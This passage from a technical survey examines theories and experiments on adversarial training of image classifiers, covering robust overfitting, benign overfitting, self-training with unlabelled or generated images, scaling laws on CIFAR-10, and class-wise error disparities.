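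Li and Li prove that a network with ReLU units (which output the larger of their input and zero) can represent this classifier with only about $nD$ extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of training inputs and $D$ is the number of coordinates in each. The extra units estimate the distance to each training input and switch on inside its ball. For CIFAR-10, $nD$ is about 150 million. Li and Li also show that there are distributions with well-separated classes on which every network needs a number of parameters exponential in $D$ to be robust on fresh inputs. They suggest that adversarial training may end in memorisation because memorisation takes far fewer parameters.

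The comparison is between an upper bound for all separated distributions and a lower bound for the worst one. Nobody has shown that photographs resemble the worst case, and the improvement in robust accuracy since 2020 suggests that they don't. The size argument also cannot explain the rise that Rice and colleagues measured, because the early checkpoint and the worse final one have the same number of parameters.

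#### A theorem about training

Li and Li's second argument follows gradient descent on artificial data, so it could in principle explain a change during training. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal $y\mu w^\star$, where $w^\star$ has length 1 and $\mu$ is the strength of the signal. The other patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate, at right angles to $w^\star$. The learner is a two-layer convolutional network that applies the same filters to every patch and raises the result to an odd power $q$, such as 3. Up to a constant factor, its margin on an example is

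$$\mu^qU+V,$$

where $U$ measures how strongly the filters respond to $w^\star$ and $V$ is the contribution of the noise patches. The adversary may only weaken the signal, which changes the margin to $(\mu-\varepsilon)^qU+V$. Li and Li set the budget so close to $\mu$ that the attack leaves only a fraction of about $1/\sqrt d$ of the signal, or less, where $d$ is the dimension of a patch. With $d=100$ and $q=3$, the signal's contribution to the margin falls to about a thousandth.

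The training loss is a weighted average of the losses on unperturbed and attacked inputs, and training goes through three phases.

1. The response $U$ to the signal grows until $\mu^qU$ is large enough to classify unperturbed inputs correctly.
2. $U$ then almost stops growing. The loss on unperturbed inputs is already small, and attacked inputs contain too little signal to increase $U$ much.
3. The loss on attacked training inputs is still large, and the network lowers it by fitting the noise in each training example. This continues until $V$ alone gives every training example a positive margin.

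The memorised noise does not help on a fresh input, because the noise there is new. The unperturbed input still has a positive margin from the signal, but after an attack almost nothing but random noise remains, so the robust test error is at least about one half. A robust classifier does exist in this model, since one that responds only to $w^\star$ would classify every attacked input correctly. Memorising the noise takes time proportional to $n$, because each example's noise affects only one of the $n$ terms in the average loss, while the time needed to learn the signal does not depend on $n$.

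The mechanism resembles that of the directed attacks of Clarysse and colleagues, where the adversary weakens the signal and leaves the noise alone. It depends on the same restriction, because an adversary that could also change the noise patches could attack the memorised noise. The theorem also describes only the end of a long training run and does not show that the robust test error was lower earlier. It therefore explains a large robust generalisation gap, which is what Li and Li mean by robust overfitting, but not a rise in robust test error during training.

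In their simulation with 20 training examples, the network reached 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% standard test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. The perfect robust training accuracy shows that the network memorised the training data. The low robust test accuracy is weak evidence for the theorem, because the reported perturbation budget, 10, equals the signal strength. At that budget the adversary can erase the signal completely, so no classifier can exceed 50% robust test accuracy.

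Li and Li trained networks of different sizes on real images. Small networks trained adversarially on MNIST assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training. Robust training accuracy jumped from about 12% to 99% once the network was large enough. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 64% for the narrowest network to 99.6% for one ten times as wide. These results support the claim that fitting attacked training images takes more capacity than fitting unperturbed ones, but they do not show that the larger networks fit the attacked images by memorising a ball around each training image.

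### The learning rate and the curvature of the loss

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, try to explain why the error rises just after the learning rate falls. They use a PAC-Bayesian bound, as Xiao and colleagues did in the previous section, but apply it at each stage of training. Let $Q_t$ be the distribution of the network's weights after $t$ steps, which is random because SGD picks its batches of examples at random. For a loss with a fixed upper limit, with high probability,

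$$\mathbb E_{Q_t}[\text{population robust loss}]\le\mathbb E_{Q_t}[\text{empirical robust loss}]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P)}{\beta}+\text{constant}.$$

Here $P$ is a Gaussian distribution fixed before training, $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far $Q_t$ has moved from it, and $\beta$ is a free parameter, usually of order $\sqrt n$.

To calculate $Q_t$, Xu and Zhang approximate the training loss near the current weights by a quadratic function. They also assume that $Q_t$ is Gaussian and that the noise in the gradients lines up with the directions of curvature. SGD with momentum, which adds a fraction $\kappa$ of the previous step to each new one, then becomes a linear system with random input. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$ and the gradient noise has variance $\gamma$, the weights settle down to fluctuations with variance

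$$s^2=\frac{a}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{\lambda\left(2-\frac{a\lambda}{1+\kappa}\right)} .$$

The fluctuations settle only if the curvature $\lambda$ is below $2(1+\kappa)/a$, where $a$ is the learning rate. Above that limit, the steps overshoot and the fluctuations grow without bound. With $\kappa=0.9$, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. Just after a cut in the learning rate, before the fluctuations have settled, the analysis applies the same linear system step by step over short windows.

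The fluctuations add $\frac12\sum\lambda s^2$ to the average loss, a term that Xu and Zhang call the curvature-weighted variance. In their explanation of robust overfitting, a high learning rate keeps the network in regions of low curvature. When the rate falls, the fluctuations shrink at once and the robust test error drops. But the limit on the curvature is now ten times higher, and lowering the robust training loss further requires moving into regions of high curvature. The curvature-weighted variance grows again, and the robust test error rises with it.

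They checked this by training a network on CIFAR-10 and estimating the 20 largest curvatures after every epoch. Between the first and second learning rate cuts, the largest curvatures rose by a factor of 4 and the gradient noise by a factor of 2. After the second cut, the curvatures fell almost to zero in ordinary training but stayed high in adversarial training. These results agree well with the prediction that a lower learning rate permits higher curvature.

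The link from curvature to test error is weaker. Curvature cancels in the formula for $\lambda s^2$ except close to the stability limit. With $\kappa=0.9$, $\lambda=10$ and $\gamma=1$, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers $\lambda s^2$ from 0.68 to 0.051. Quadrupling the curvature then raises it only to 0.056, and doubling the noise as well raises it to 0.11. The second learning-rate cut lowers it to 0.010. Unless the gradient noise grows about tenfold in the last stage, $\lambda s^2$ ends far below its earlier values, although the robust test error is still rising.

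A more basic problem is that the curvature-weighted variance comes from expanding the empirical robust loss, so it describes how much the fluctuations raise the training loss, which falls throughout. It cannot by itself explain why the training and test losses diverge. In the bound, that difference has to come from the KL term. The part of the KL term that Xu and Zhang emphasise jumps when the learning rate falls and then stays roughly constant, while the test error keeps rising. This part would also be larger in ordinary training, where the fluctuations shrink more, but ordinary training overfits much less.

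Adversarial weight perturbation provides more direct evidence that curvature matters. This method trains the network against the worst small changes to its weights as well as its inputs, which penalises high curvature. In Xu and Zhang's experiments, it kept curvature and gradient noise low and reduced the robust generalisation gap. Training loss was also higher, so part of the benefit may come from fitting the training set less closely.

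### When overfitting does no harm

In benign overfitting, a network fits its training set almost perfectly and still does well on new inputs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that this can happen under adversarial training. According to their review, earlier work had shown the same for linear classifiers and two-layer networks, but another analysis found that overfitting in linear regression on noisy data raises the adversarial risk.

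Their data resemble those of Li and Li. Each input has $M$ patches, one with a signal of length $\mu$ and the rest with Gaussian noise perpendicular to it. Here the two classes have separate, perpendicular signals. The learner is a simplified vision transformer, a network that uses a mechanism called attention to set the weight of each patch. The adversary may move every patch by up to $\varepsilon$ in $\ell_2$ norm.

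The central quantity is the signal-to-noise ratio $\mathrm{SNR}=\mu/(\sigma\sqrt d)$. All $n$ training examples contain one of the two signals, while each has its own noise, so the learner favours the signal when $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large enough. The theorem covers two ranges of the budget:

- **Small budgets:** $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $\mu/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the width of the attention layer, and $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least a constant. Training then proceeds much as it would without an adversary, and attention learns to focus on the signal.
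- **Moderate budgets:** $\varepsilon$ is larger than this but at most of order $\mu$, and $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least of order $1/\ell_0$, where $\ell_0$ is the robust training loss one wants to reach. The attack keeps attention from learning, all patches get nearly equal weight, and the network behaves like a linear model.

Under these and some technical conditions, the robust training loss falls to $\ell_0$, and the robust test error is at most

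$$\exp\!\left(-C\,\frac{(\mu-\varepsilon)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. The number of examples affects whether the theorem applies but does not appear in the bound.

The constant in "of order $\mu$" is important. If attention is uniform, the signal is only one of $M$ patches in the average, while the adversary can move all $M$. A linear model can then be robust on both classes only if $\varepsilon<\mu/(\sqrt2M)$, which for $M=16$ is about 4% of the signal. No classifier can be robust once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\mu/\sqrt2$, because the adversary can then move both signals to the point halfway between them. The true range of budgets is narrower than the one Zhang and colleagues call almost tight, and they prove a failure only for $\varepsilon\geq\mu$.

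In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with 2 to 22 training examples and a perturbation budget of 5% of the signal, test accuracy rose from low to high roughly where $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ passed a constant, as predicted. The theorem does not cover these simulations, which used $d=1{,}024$. It requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^2d_h/\ell_0^2$, which for 22 examples would be about 600 million if the constant were 1. The agreement suggests that this condition is much stricter than necessary. Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet showed a similar pattern, but the noise there was Gaussian noise they had added to the images.

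The contrast with Li and Li comes mainly from the adversary's budget. In Li and Li's simulation, $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 20, so the signal is strong by this measure, but the adversary can remove all of it. The network can then fit the attacked training inputs only by memorising noise. With a budget of a few per cent of the signal, the network can fit them by using the signal.

Rice and colleagues measured rises that show overfitting is not benign for the usual image datasets and budgets. We cannot tell from the theorem which of its conditions fails there, because nobody knows what to use for $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in a photograph.

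## Unlabelled and generated data: from a Gaussian theorem to image classifiers

Extra training images were the only remedy in the previous section that clearly improved on early stopping. Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness also takes more examples in the Gaussian model, but their lower bound applies to labelled examples, and labels are often the expensive part of a dataset. Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples do not need labels in the Gaussian model, then tested this prediction on photographs.

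### Why the extra examples need no labels

Their procedure, self-training, uses the label-weighted mean twice.

1. Compute the label-weighted mean $\hat w$ of a few labelled examples.
2. Give each unlabelled input $x$ the label $\mathrm{sign}(\hat w^\top x)$, called a pseudo-label.
3. Compute the label-weighted mean again, this time from the pseudo-labelled inputs.

Suppose a share $p$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong. An input with the right label contributes $\theta$ plus noise to the second mean, and one with the wrong label contributes $-\theta$ plus noise. With $m$ unlabelled inputs the new weights are approximately

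$$(1-2p)\,\theta+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,g ,$$

where $g$ is again a vector of standard normal numbers. (A pseudo-label also depends on the noise in its own input, but only along the direction of $\hat w$, which matters little when $d$ is large.) Only the direction of the weights counts, so one can divide by $1-2p$. The result has the same distribution as the mean of $m(1-2p)^2$ correctly labelled examples. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, nine unlabelled inputs are worth one labelled example. Any error rate below one half will do if there are enough inputs.

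Carmon and colleagues set $\|\theta\|_2^2=d$ and $\sigma^2=\sqrt{n_0d}$, so that $n_0$ labelled examples give a standard error of at most 1/3. They prove that either of the following is enough for an expected robust error of at most 0.1% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack:

- $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0d}$ labelled examples, or
- $n_0$ labelled examples and $288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0d}$ unlabelled inputs.

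Both statements require $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ to exceed an unspecified constant. The second count is 72 times the first, mainly because the proof allows for very poor pseudo-labels, with $1-2p$ as low as 1/6, which contributes a factor of 36.

For example, let $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $n_0=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, with every coordinate of $\theta$ equal to 1. Then $\sigma$ is about 56. Ten labelled examples give a standard error of 16% and a robust error of practically 100%. By the formula for $\mathrm{err}_\varepsilon(w)$, a robust error of 0.1% requires about 1,600 labelled examples, or the original ten plus about 3,400 unlabelled inputs. The theorem's counts are about 3,200 labelled examples and 228,000 unlabelled inputs, so its constants are again much too large to predict a sample size.

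Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently proved a parallel result in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* They keep the noise level of Schmidt and colleagues, at which one labelled example is enough for accurate classification. Adding on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs to that one example gives a robust error of at most 1%. This sample size matches the labelled case up to a constant factor.

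Both theorems assume that the unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues also analyse the case where only a share $\alpha$ of them does and the rest are pure noise. The signal in the second mean then shrinks by a further factor of $\alpha$, so the total number of inputs has to grow by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. In the example above, if half the inputs are irrelevant, self-training needs about 13,600 instead of 3,400. They prove that this growth is necessary for self-training, up to constant factors.

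### Robust self-training on CIFAR-10

For photographs, Carmon and colleagues changed the last step and called the method robust self-training.

1. They took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection built from web searches, of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Most of its images show something other than the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They therefore trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else, kept the 50,000 images it scored highest for each of the ten classes, and excluded any close to a CIFAR-10 test image.
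2. They trained an ordinary network on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. It had a standard accuracy of 96.0%, and they used it to label the 500,000 extra images.
3. They trained a second network robustly on all 550,000 images, with half of each batch from CIFAR-10 and half from the extra set.

The third step uses the TRADES loss, which is the sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image. The second measures how much an attack can change the network's predicted probabilities, and it does not involve the label. Uesato and colleagues expect unlabelled images to help for the same reason. Most of the robust error of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks is boundary error, which training can reduce by making predictions more stable, with or without labels.

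Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the network of Carmon and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without extra images. Standard accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. At a budget of 2/255, certified accuracy, the share of images provably classified correctly under every allowed perturbation, rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, so the gain is not an artefact of weak attacks. Rice and colleagues found a gain from such images even with early stopping, which shows that the benefit does not come only from avoiding robust overfitting.

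The house-number dataset SVHN comes with 531,000 additional labelled images, so it can be used to test directly how much the labels matter. Carmon and colleagues measured robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and found 75.3% without these images, 86.0% when the images were given pseudo-labels and 86.4% with their true labels.

Uesato and colleagues found nearly the same result on CIFAR-10 with far fewer labels. With 4,000 labelled images, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, and adding the same images with labels raised it to 55.5%. The unlabelled images gave about 94% of the improvement that the labelled ones did. The paper reports 97.6%, but that is close to the ratio of the two final accuracies, which includes the 32.5% reached without extra images.

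They also varied the quality of the pseudo-labels. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the error rate of the labelling network rose from 7% to 23%. At 48%, it was still 6.3 points higher than without the extra images. By contrast, in ordinary training with the same pseudo-labels, standard accuracy fell almost as fast as the labels got worse. So the prediction that imperfect labels are enough holds up well on photographs.

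Another part of the Gaussian argument does not hold for image classifiers. Its second stage involves no adversary, because $\theta$ is both the most accurate and the most robust direction, so a better estimate of it is automatically more robust. But when Carmon and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on the same 550,000 images, its standard accuracy was 96.4% and its robust accuracy was 0%. Extra images improve robustness only if the training also includes attacks or noise.

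#### A remedy for lost accuracy

The rise in standard accuracy fits Raghunathan and colleagues' finite-sample explanation of the trade-off, which they proposed to remedy with self-training. Unlabelled inputs show which inputs are common, so the learner can avoid changing the weights that affect its predictions on them.

Take the earlier example with three inputs, true weights $(2,0,1)$ and a training set containing only $e_3$. Ordinary training returned $(0,0,1)$, and adversarial training returned $(1,1,1)$. Now require the same robustness, $w_1+w_2=2$ with $w_3=1$, but choose the weights whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary model. This means minimising

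$$0.01\,w_1^2+0.495\,w_2^2 ,$$

where the coefficients are the probabilities of $e_1$ and $e_2$. The solution is about $(1.96,\,0.04,\,1)$. Its mean squared error on unperturbed inputs is 0.0008, compared with 0.04 for the ordinary model and 0.51 for the adversarially trained one. The pseudo-label for the rare input $e_1$ is wrong, but the robustness constraint overrides it.

### Which extra images help

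The theorems assume that unlabelled inputs come from the data distribution, but web images match it only roughly. In the experiment with 4,000 labels, Uesato and colleagues replaced the 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images with images from the Tiny Images collection, and robust accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. This was still much better than using no extra images.

They then added Tiny Images to the full CIFAR-10 training set, using the same network architecture throughout:

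| Extra images | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Robust accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| none (TRADES) | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 58.0% | 49.0% |

With 200,000 images, the gain was 5.1 points under the usual attack but only 0.8 under the stronger one. A much deeper network raised the gain under the stronger attack to 3.7 points, because the original network could not fit the enlarged training set well. The gain from extra data can therefore depend considerably on the attack and the size of the network.

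Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop at 500,000 to images that do not belong to any CIFAR-10 class. But Carmon and colleagues filtered the same collection differently and got good results with a set of the same size. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that increasing the set from 200,000 to 500,000 images added 1.83 points, and that a newly filtered set of 500,000 beat the one from Carmon and colleagues by 0.71 points. The filter evidently matters as much as the number of images. Carmon and colleagues found that robust self-training still brought a noticeable gain even when half the extra images were irrelevant ones chosen at random.

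These "unlabelled" images were selected using label information. Uesato and colleagues first kept only images that web searches for the class names had returned, which is a weak label. Both groups then ranked the images with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labels. The SVHN experiment and the one with 4,000 labels test the theorem more cleanly, since their extra images came from an existing dataset with the labels removed.

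### Images from a generator

Later researchers replaced the web images with images from a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training set. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) credit Gowal and colleagues (2021), among others, with showing that large generated datasets improve robustness, and Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) with showing that better generators improve it further. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

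It is surprising that training on generated images helps. If the generator was fitted only to the 50,000 training images, its output depends only on those images and on random numbers, so it contains no further information about the distribution. Some algorithm could have learned from the original 50,000 images anything that a classifier learns from the generated ones.

The Gaussian model shows both how a generator fails and how it succeeds. In the earlier case with $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.35$, the label-weighted mean of one example had a robust error of 82%. Suppose a generator uses this one example, multiplied by its label, as its estimate of $\theta$ and produces new examples by adding noise to it. The label-weighted mean of the generated examples converges to the estimate the learner already had, so the robust error is still 82% after a million generated examples.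 With only a few, it is higher.

Now suppose the generator's design restricts $\theta$ to two possibilities, all coordinates $+1$ or all $-1$. As in the earlier section, where the learner knew of this restriction, one real example is enough to tell which. The generated examples then have the right distribution, and four of them reduce the same learner's robust error to 0.002%. The improvement comes entirely from the restriction built into the generator. If the restriction were false, the generated examples would have the wrong mean, and generating more would not correct it.

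On photographs, a generator can help for a similar reason if its architecture and training suit images better than adversarial training of a classifier does. It may learn some regularities from 50,000 images that the classifier would miss while memorising those images. Generated images also prevent memorisation. If every training step uses new images, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the robust risk on the generator's distribution, so the robust generalisation gap disappears for that distribution. However, the generator's distribution still differs from the real one. A generator cannot supply kinds of images that its training set gives no hint of, and its errors can recur across millions of generated images.

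### What 238 training runs predict

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on network size and on the number and quality of generated images. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, normally using each image once. They report 238 training runs. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. They obtained seven datasets with FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54 by stopping some generators after fewer steps.

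One of the formulas they fitted to the robust test loss is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^a}+\frac{B\,(1+q)^{b'}}{D^{\,b}}+E\,(1+q)^{e},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of images and $q$ the FID. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the runs. The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. With a generator of FID 1.76 the fitted floor is 0.56, and for perfect images it is 0.48. A second formula, which also fits the worst dataset, gives 0.55 and 0.52.

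The generator's quality also affects how to divide additional compute between a larger network and a larger dataset. With good generators, both should grow at about the same rate. With the worst generator, most of the increase should go to the network, because additional poor images help little.

The fitted formulas implied that the network of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for the compute used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same compute, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues set a CIFAR-10 record in 2024, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% under the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Its standard accuracy was 93.68%. It trained on 500 million generated samples, about 300 million of them distinct, with one real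 image for every seven generated ones. A network trained on generated images alone reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%, so most of the recent gain does not require real images in the final training.

Extrapolating the formulas to unlimited computation and perfect images gives a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that would require about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors then current. The prediction is uncertain because their best network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so they are extrapolating by a factor of up to a billion, and nobody has trained on images with an FID of zero. The formulas also describe only one family of architectures and one way of training, and a better method could have a different limit.

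### Attacked images that mislead people

A limit of 90% would be puzzling if people could still recognise every attacked image, so Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their own team to classify the 2,629 test images on which attacks had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. Assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

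They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because too few of the people, or too few answers from the language model GPT-4, gave the original label with enough confidence. Some of these images showed no clearly visible object. For 39% of the 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%.

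This is direct evidence for Suggala and colleagues' objection that the usual definition of robust error counts perturbations that change the true label. It also qualifies an argument from the section on accuracy, where Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. They measured only images in the dataset, and an attack can turn a picture of a horse into something that looks like a deer but doesn't match any deer picture in CIFAR-10.

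The agreement between 90.46% and the predicted limit is less convincing. Three people from the research team are a small sample, and the attacks targeted a network, so the figure does not measure people's robustness to attacks designed to fool them. The figure also depends on which network the attacks targeted. Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on more robust networks mislead people more often, so the share of invalid images may rise as networks improve.

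### How fast robustness improves with data

In the Gaussian model, robust error falls abruptly once there is enough data. In this section's first example, it is about 97% with 300 labelled data points, 50% with 600 and 0.1% with 1,600. Image classifiers improve far more gradually. Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain of 500,000, though they warn that difficulties in tuning make the trend hard to assess.

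Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured the trend on subsets of CIFAR-10, training for proportionally more epochs on smaller subsets to keep the computation equal. Certified accuracy under a small $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 rose by about 5 points with each doubling of the data. More computation with the same data helped much less. They used networks whose output can't change faster than their input, which makes the guarantee easy to compute but gives lower figures than a test with attacks. On all three datasets they tried, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of images.

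They also construct a problem that needs far more data than the Gaussian model. The first $d-1$ coordinates are random values of $\pm1$, and a function $\phi$, chosen at random from all possible ones, assigns each combination a label. The last coordinate is $\delta$ times the label, for a tiny $\delta$.

An ordinary learner reads the label from the last coordinate and makes no mistakes. An adversary with budget $\delta$ can set that coordinate to zero, and the learner then needs $\phi$ to predict the label. For a combination absent from the training set, its prediction is no better than a random guess. With 27 coordinates there are 67 million combinations, so after a million examples every learner has an average robust accuracy below 51%. A perfectly robust classifier exists, because the adversary cannot noticeably change the other coordinates, but learning it takes a number of examples exponential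 in $d$.

Pseudo-labels are freely available and always right in this problem, but they don't solve it, because the learner needs to see most of the combinations. A generator would not help either, because it too would have to guess the label of any combination outside its training set. The reduction in labels that Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues prove can therefore hold even when the learner needs more inputs than it can feasibly get.

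Prach and Lampert found a milder version of this structure in the photographs of CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The last 2,560 of the 3,072 directions together contain only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on those alone reached about 85% test accuracy. The first 16 directions contain about 72% of the variance, but training on them alone gave only 43%. When they kept both groups and removed the directions in between, ordinary training reached 86% and robust training 35%. Much of what an ordinary classifier uses is therefore too faint to survive an attack. This would also explain why ordinary self-training gave no robustness on CIFAR-10, where the accurate and robust solutions differ, unlike in the Gaussian model.

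More training data does have some effect on robustness to milder disturbances, even without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with disturbances such as geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. These disturbances have no norm limit and do not use the network's gradients, so the results are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10.

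On average, the rate of successful attacks fell by 3.2 points with ten times as many training images and by 13.4 points with ten times as many parameters. Larger models in this collection also tended to have more training data, so each figure includes part of the other factor's effect. The best model was trained on a carefully selected dataset, and two models trained on about 155 times as much data performed almost as well.

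## Gaussian theorems used to justify new training methods

Papers that propose a new form of adversarial training often pair experiments on deep networks with a theorem about Gaussian data, which is meant to explain why the method should work. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses such a theorem to motivate a method that evens out errors between classes. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses one to motivate a penalty that should raise both accuracy and robustness. Both methods improve results on image datasets, but each paper's argument from theorem to method includes a step that the theorem does not support.

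| | Xu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Two Gaussian classes, one more spread out; a known distribution; linear classifiers | Two Gaussian classes, equally spread out; few labelled examples and many fresh unlabelled inputs |
| Result | The most robust classifier makes more errors on the spread-out class and fewer on the other | About $\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs are enough for a low robust error |
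| Method | More weight, or a larger perturbation budget, for classes with high error | Weaker attacks on some images, and a penalty that compares altered copies of each training image |
| Experiments | Errors of the worst class on CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Standard and robust accuracy on three image datasets |
| Unsupported step | From a shifted threshold in a linear model to retraining a network class by class | From fresh inputs to altered copies |

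### Errors that differ between classes

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises the error much more for some classes than for others, although the training set contains equally many images of each. Xu and colleagues measured the following error rates for a ResNet-18, a common image network, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255:

| Class | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
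|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

After ordinary training, the robust error was 100% for every class. Differences in robust accuracy between classes are common. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports gaps of up to 40 to 50 points on several image datasets, and of 6 points even on MNIST.

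Adversarial training also lowers average accuracy, so the wider differences in accuracy between classes might be only a by-product of that drop. Xu and colleagues built a Gaussian problem to show that adversarial training can widen these differences without changing the average much. The classes are equally likely and have means $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where every coordinate of $\theta$ equals $\eta$. The noise has standard deviation $K\sigma$ in the positive class and $\sigma$ in the negative one, with $K>1$.

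For $\varepsilon<\eta$, the best linear classifier weights all coordinates equally, with or without an $\ell_\infty$ attack. It therefore uses only the score

$$s=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt d}\sum_j x_j ,$$

which has mean $m=\sqrt d\,\eta/\sigma$ and standard deviation $K$ in the wide class, and mean $-m$ and standard deviation 1 in the compact class. The only remaining choice is the threshold $t$ above which the classifier answers "positive". The average error is lowest where the two densities cross, which gives

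$$(t+m)^2-\frac{(t-m)^2}{K^2}=2\log K .$$

An attack moves both means towards zero, so the most robust threshold solves the same equation with $m'=\sqrt d(\eta-\varepsilon)/\sigma$ in place of $m$. Xu and colleagues prove that this replacement always raises $t$, so the classifier assigns more inputs to the compact class.

Let $d=100$, $\sigma=1$, $K=2$, $\eta=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, so that $m=3$ and $m'=2$. The threshold moves from $-0.78$ to $-0.34$.

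| Classifier | Standard error, compact class | Standard error, wide class | Robust error, compact class | Robust error, wide class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.3% |
| Most robust | 0.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

The average standard error rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, while the difference between the classes more than doubles.

In the model, the standard error of the compact class falls, whereas for the networks on CIFAR-10 the standard error of every class rises. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and add many weak features, which a robust classifier has to ignore. Adding 2,800 coordinates with mean 0.05 to the example lowers the standard errors of the most accurate classifier to 0.2% for the compact class and 0.5% for the wide class. Those of the most robust classifier stay at 0.4% and 4.7%, so both classes now lose accuracy, and the wide class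 loses more.

The restriction to linear classifiers is a more serious limitation. In the 100-dimensional example, inputs from the wide class have a typical squared length of 409, compared with 109 for the compact class. A classifier that uses only the length misclassifies less than 0.1% of either class, even under attack. The disparity in this example therefore comes from allowing only linear classifiers, a restriction that deep networks don't have. Xu and colleagues also illustrate the effect with a small nonlinear network, but in two dimensions, where length is far less informative.

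The CIFAR-10 figures do not rule out the by-product explanation either. Adversarial training nearly tripled the average standard error, from 5.8% to 16.2%. It multiplied the error for cats by 3.1 and the error for cars by 3.4. The classes already had different error rates, so an increase by a similar factor may explain much of the wider gap in percentage points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that classes differed after ordinary training and that adversarial training made the differences worse.

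### Reweighting the classes

The method of Xu and colleagues, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), starts from an adversarially trained network and repeats two steps.

1. It measures each class's standard error and boundary error on held-out images, 300 per class.
2. If an error exceeds the average by more than a tolerance, such as 5 points, FRL gives that error more weight in the loss and trains the network further.

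When a class has a large boundary error, a variant called Remargin raises that class's perturbation budget instead of its weight. Reweighting comes from earlier research on fairness without an adversary.

The theorem does not cover FRL, but one can calculate the effect of reweighting in the Gaussian model. Giving the wide class $K$ times the weight makes the two classes' robust errors equal. In the example, both become 9.1%, only slightly above the previous average of 8.5%. Reweighting and raising the budget for the wide class both just lower the threshold, so the model gives no reason to prefer one variant to the other. Lowering the threshold reduces both the standard error and the boundary error of the wide class.

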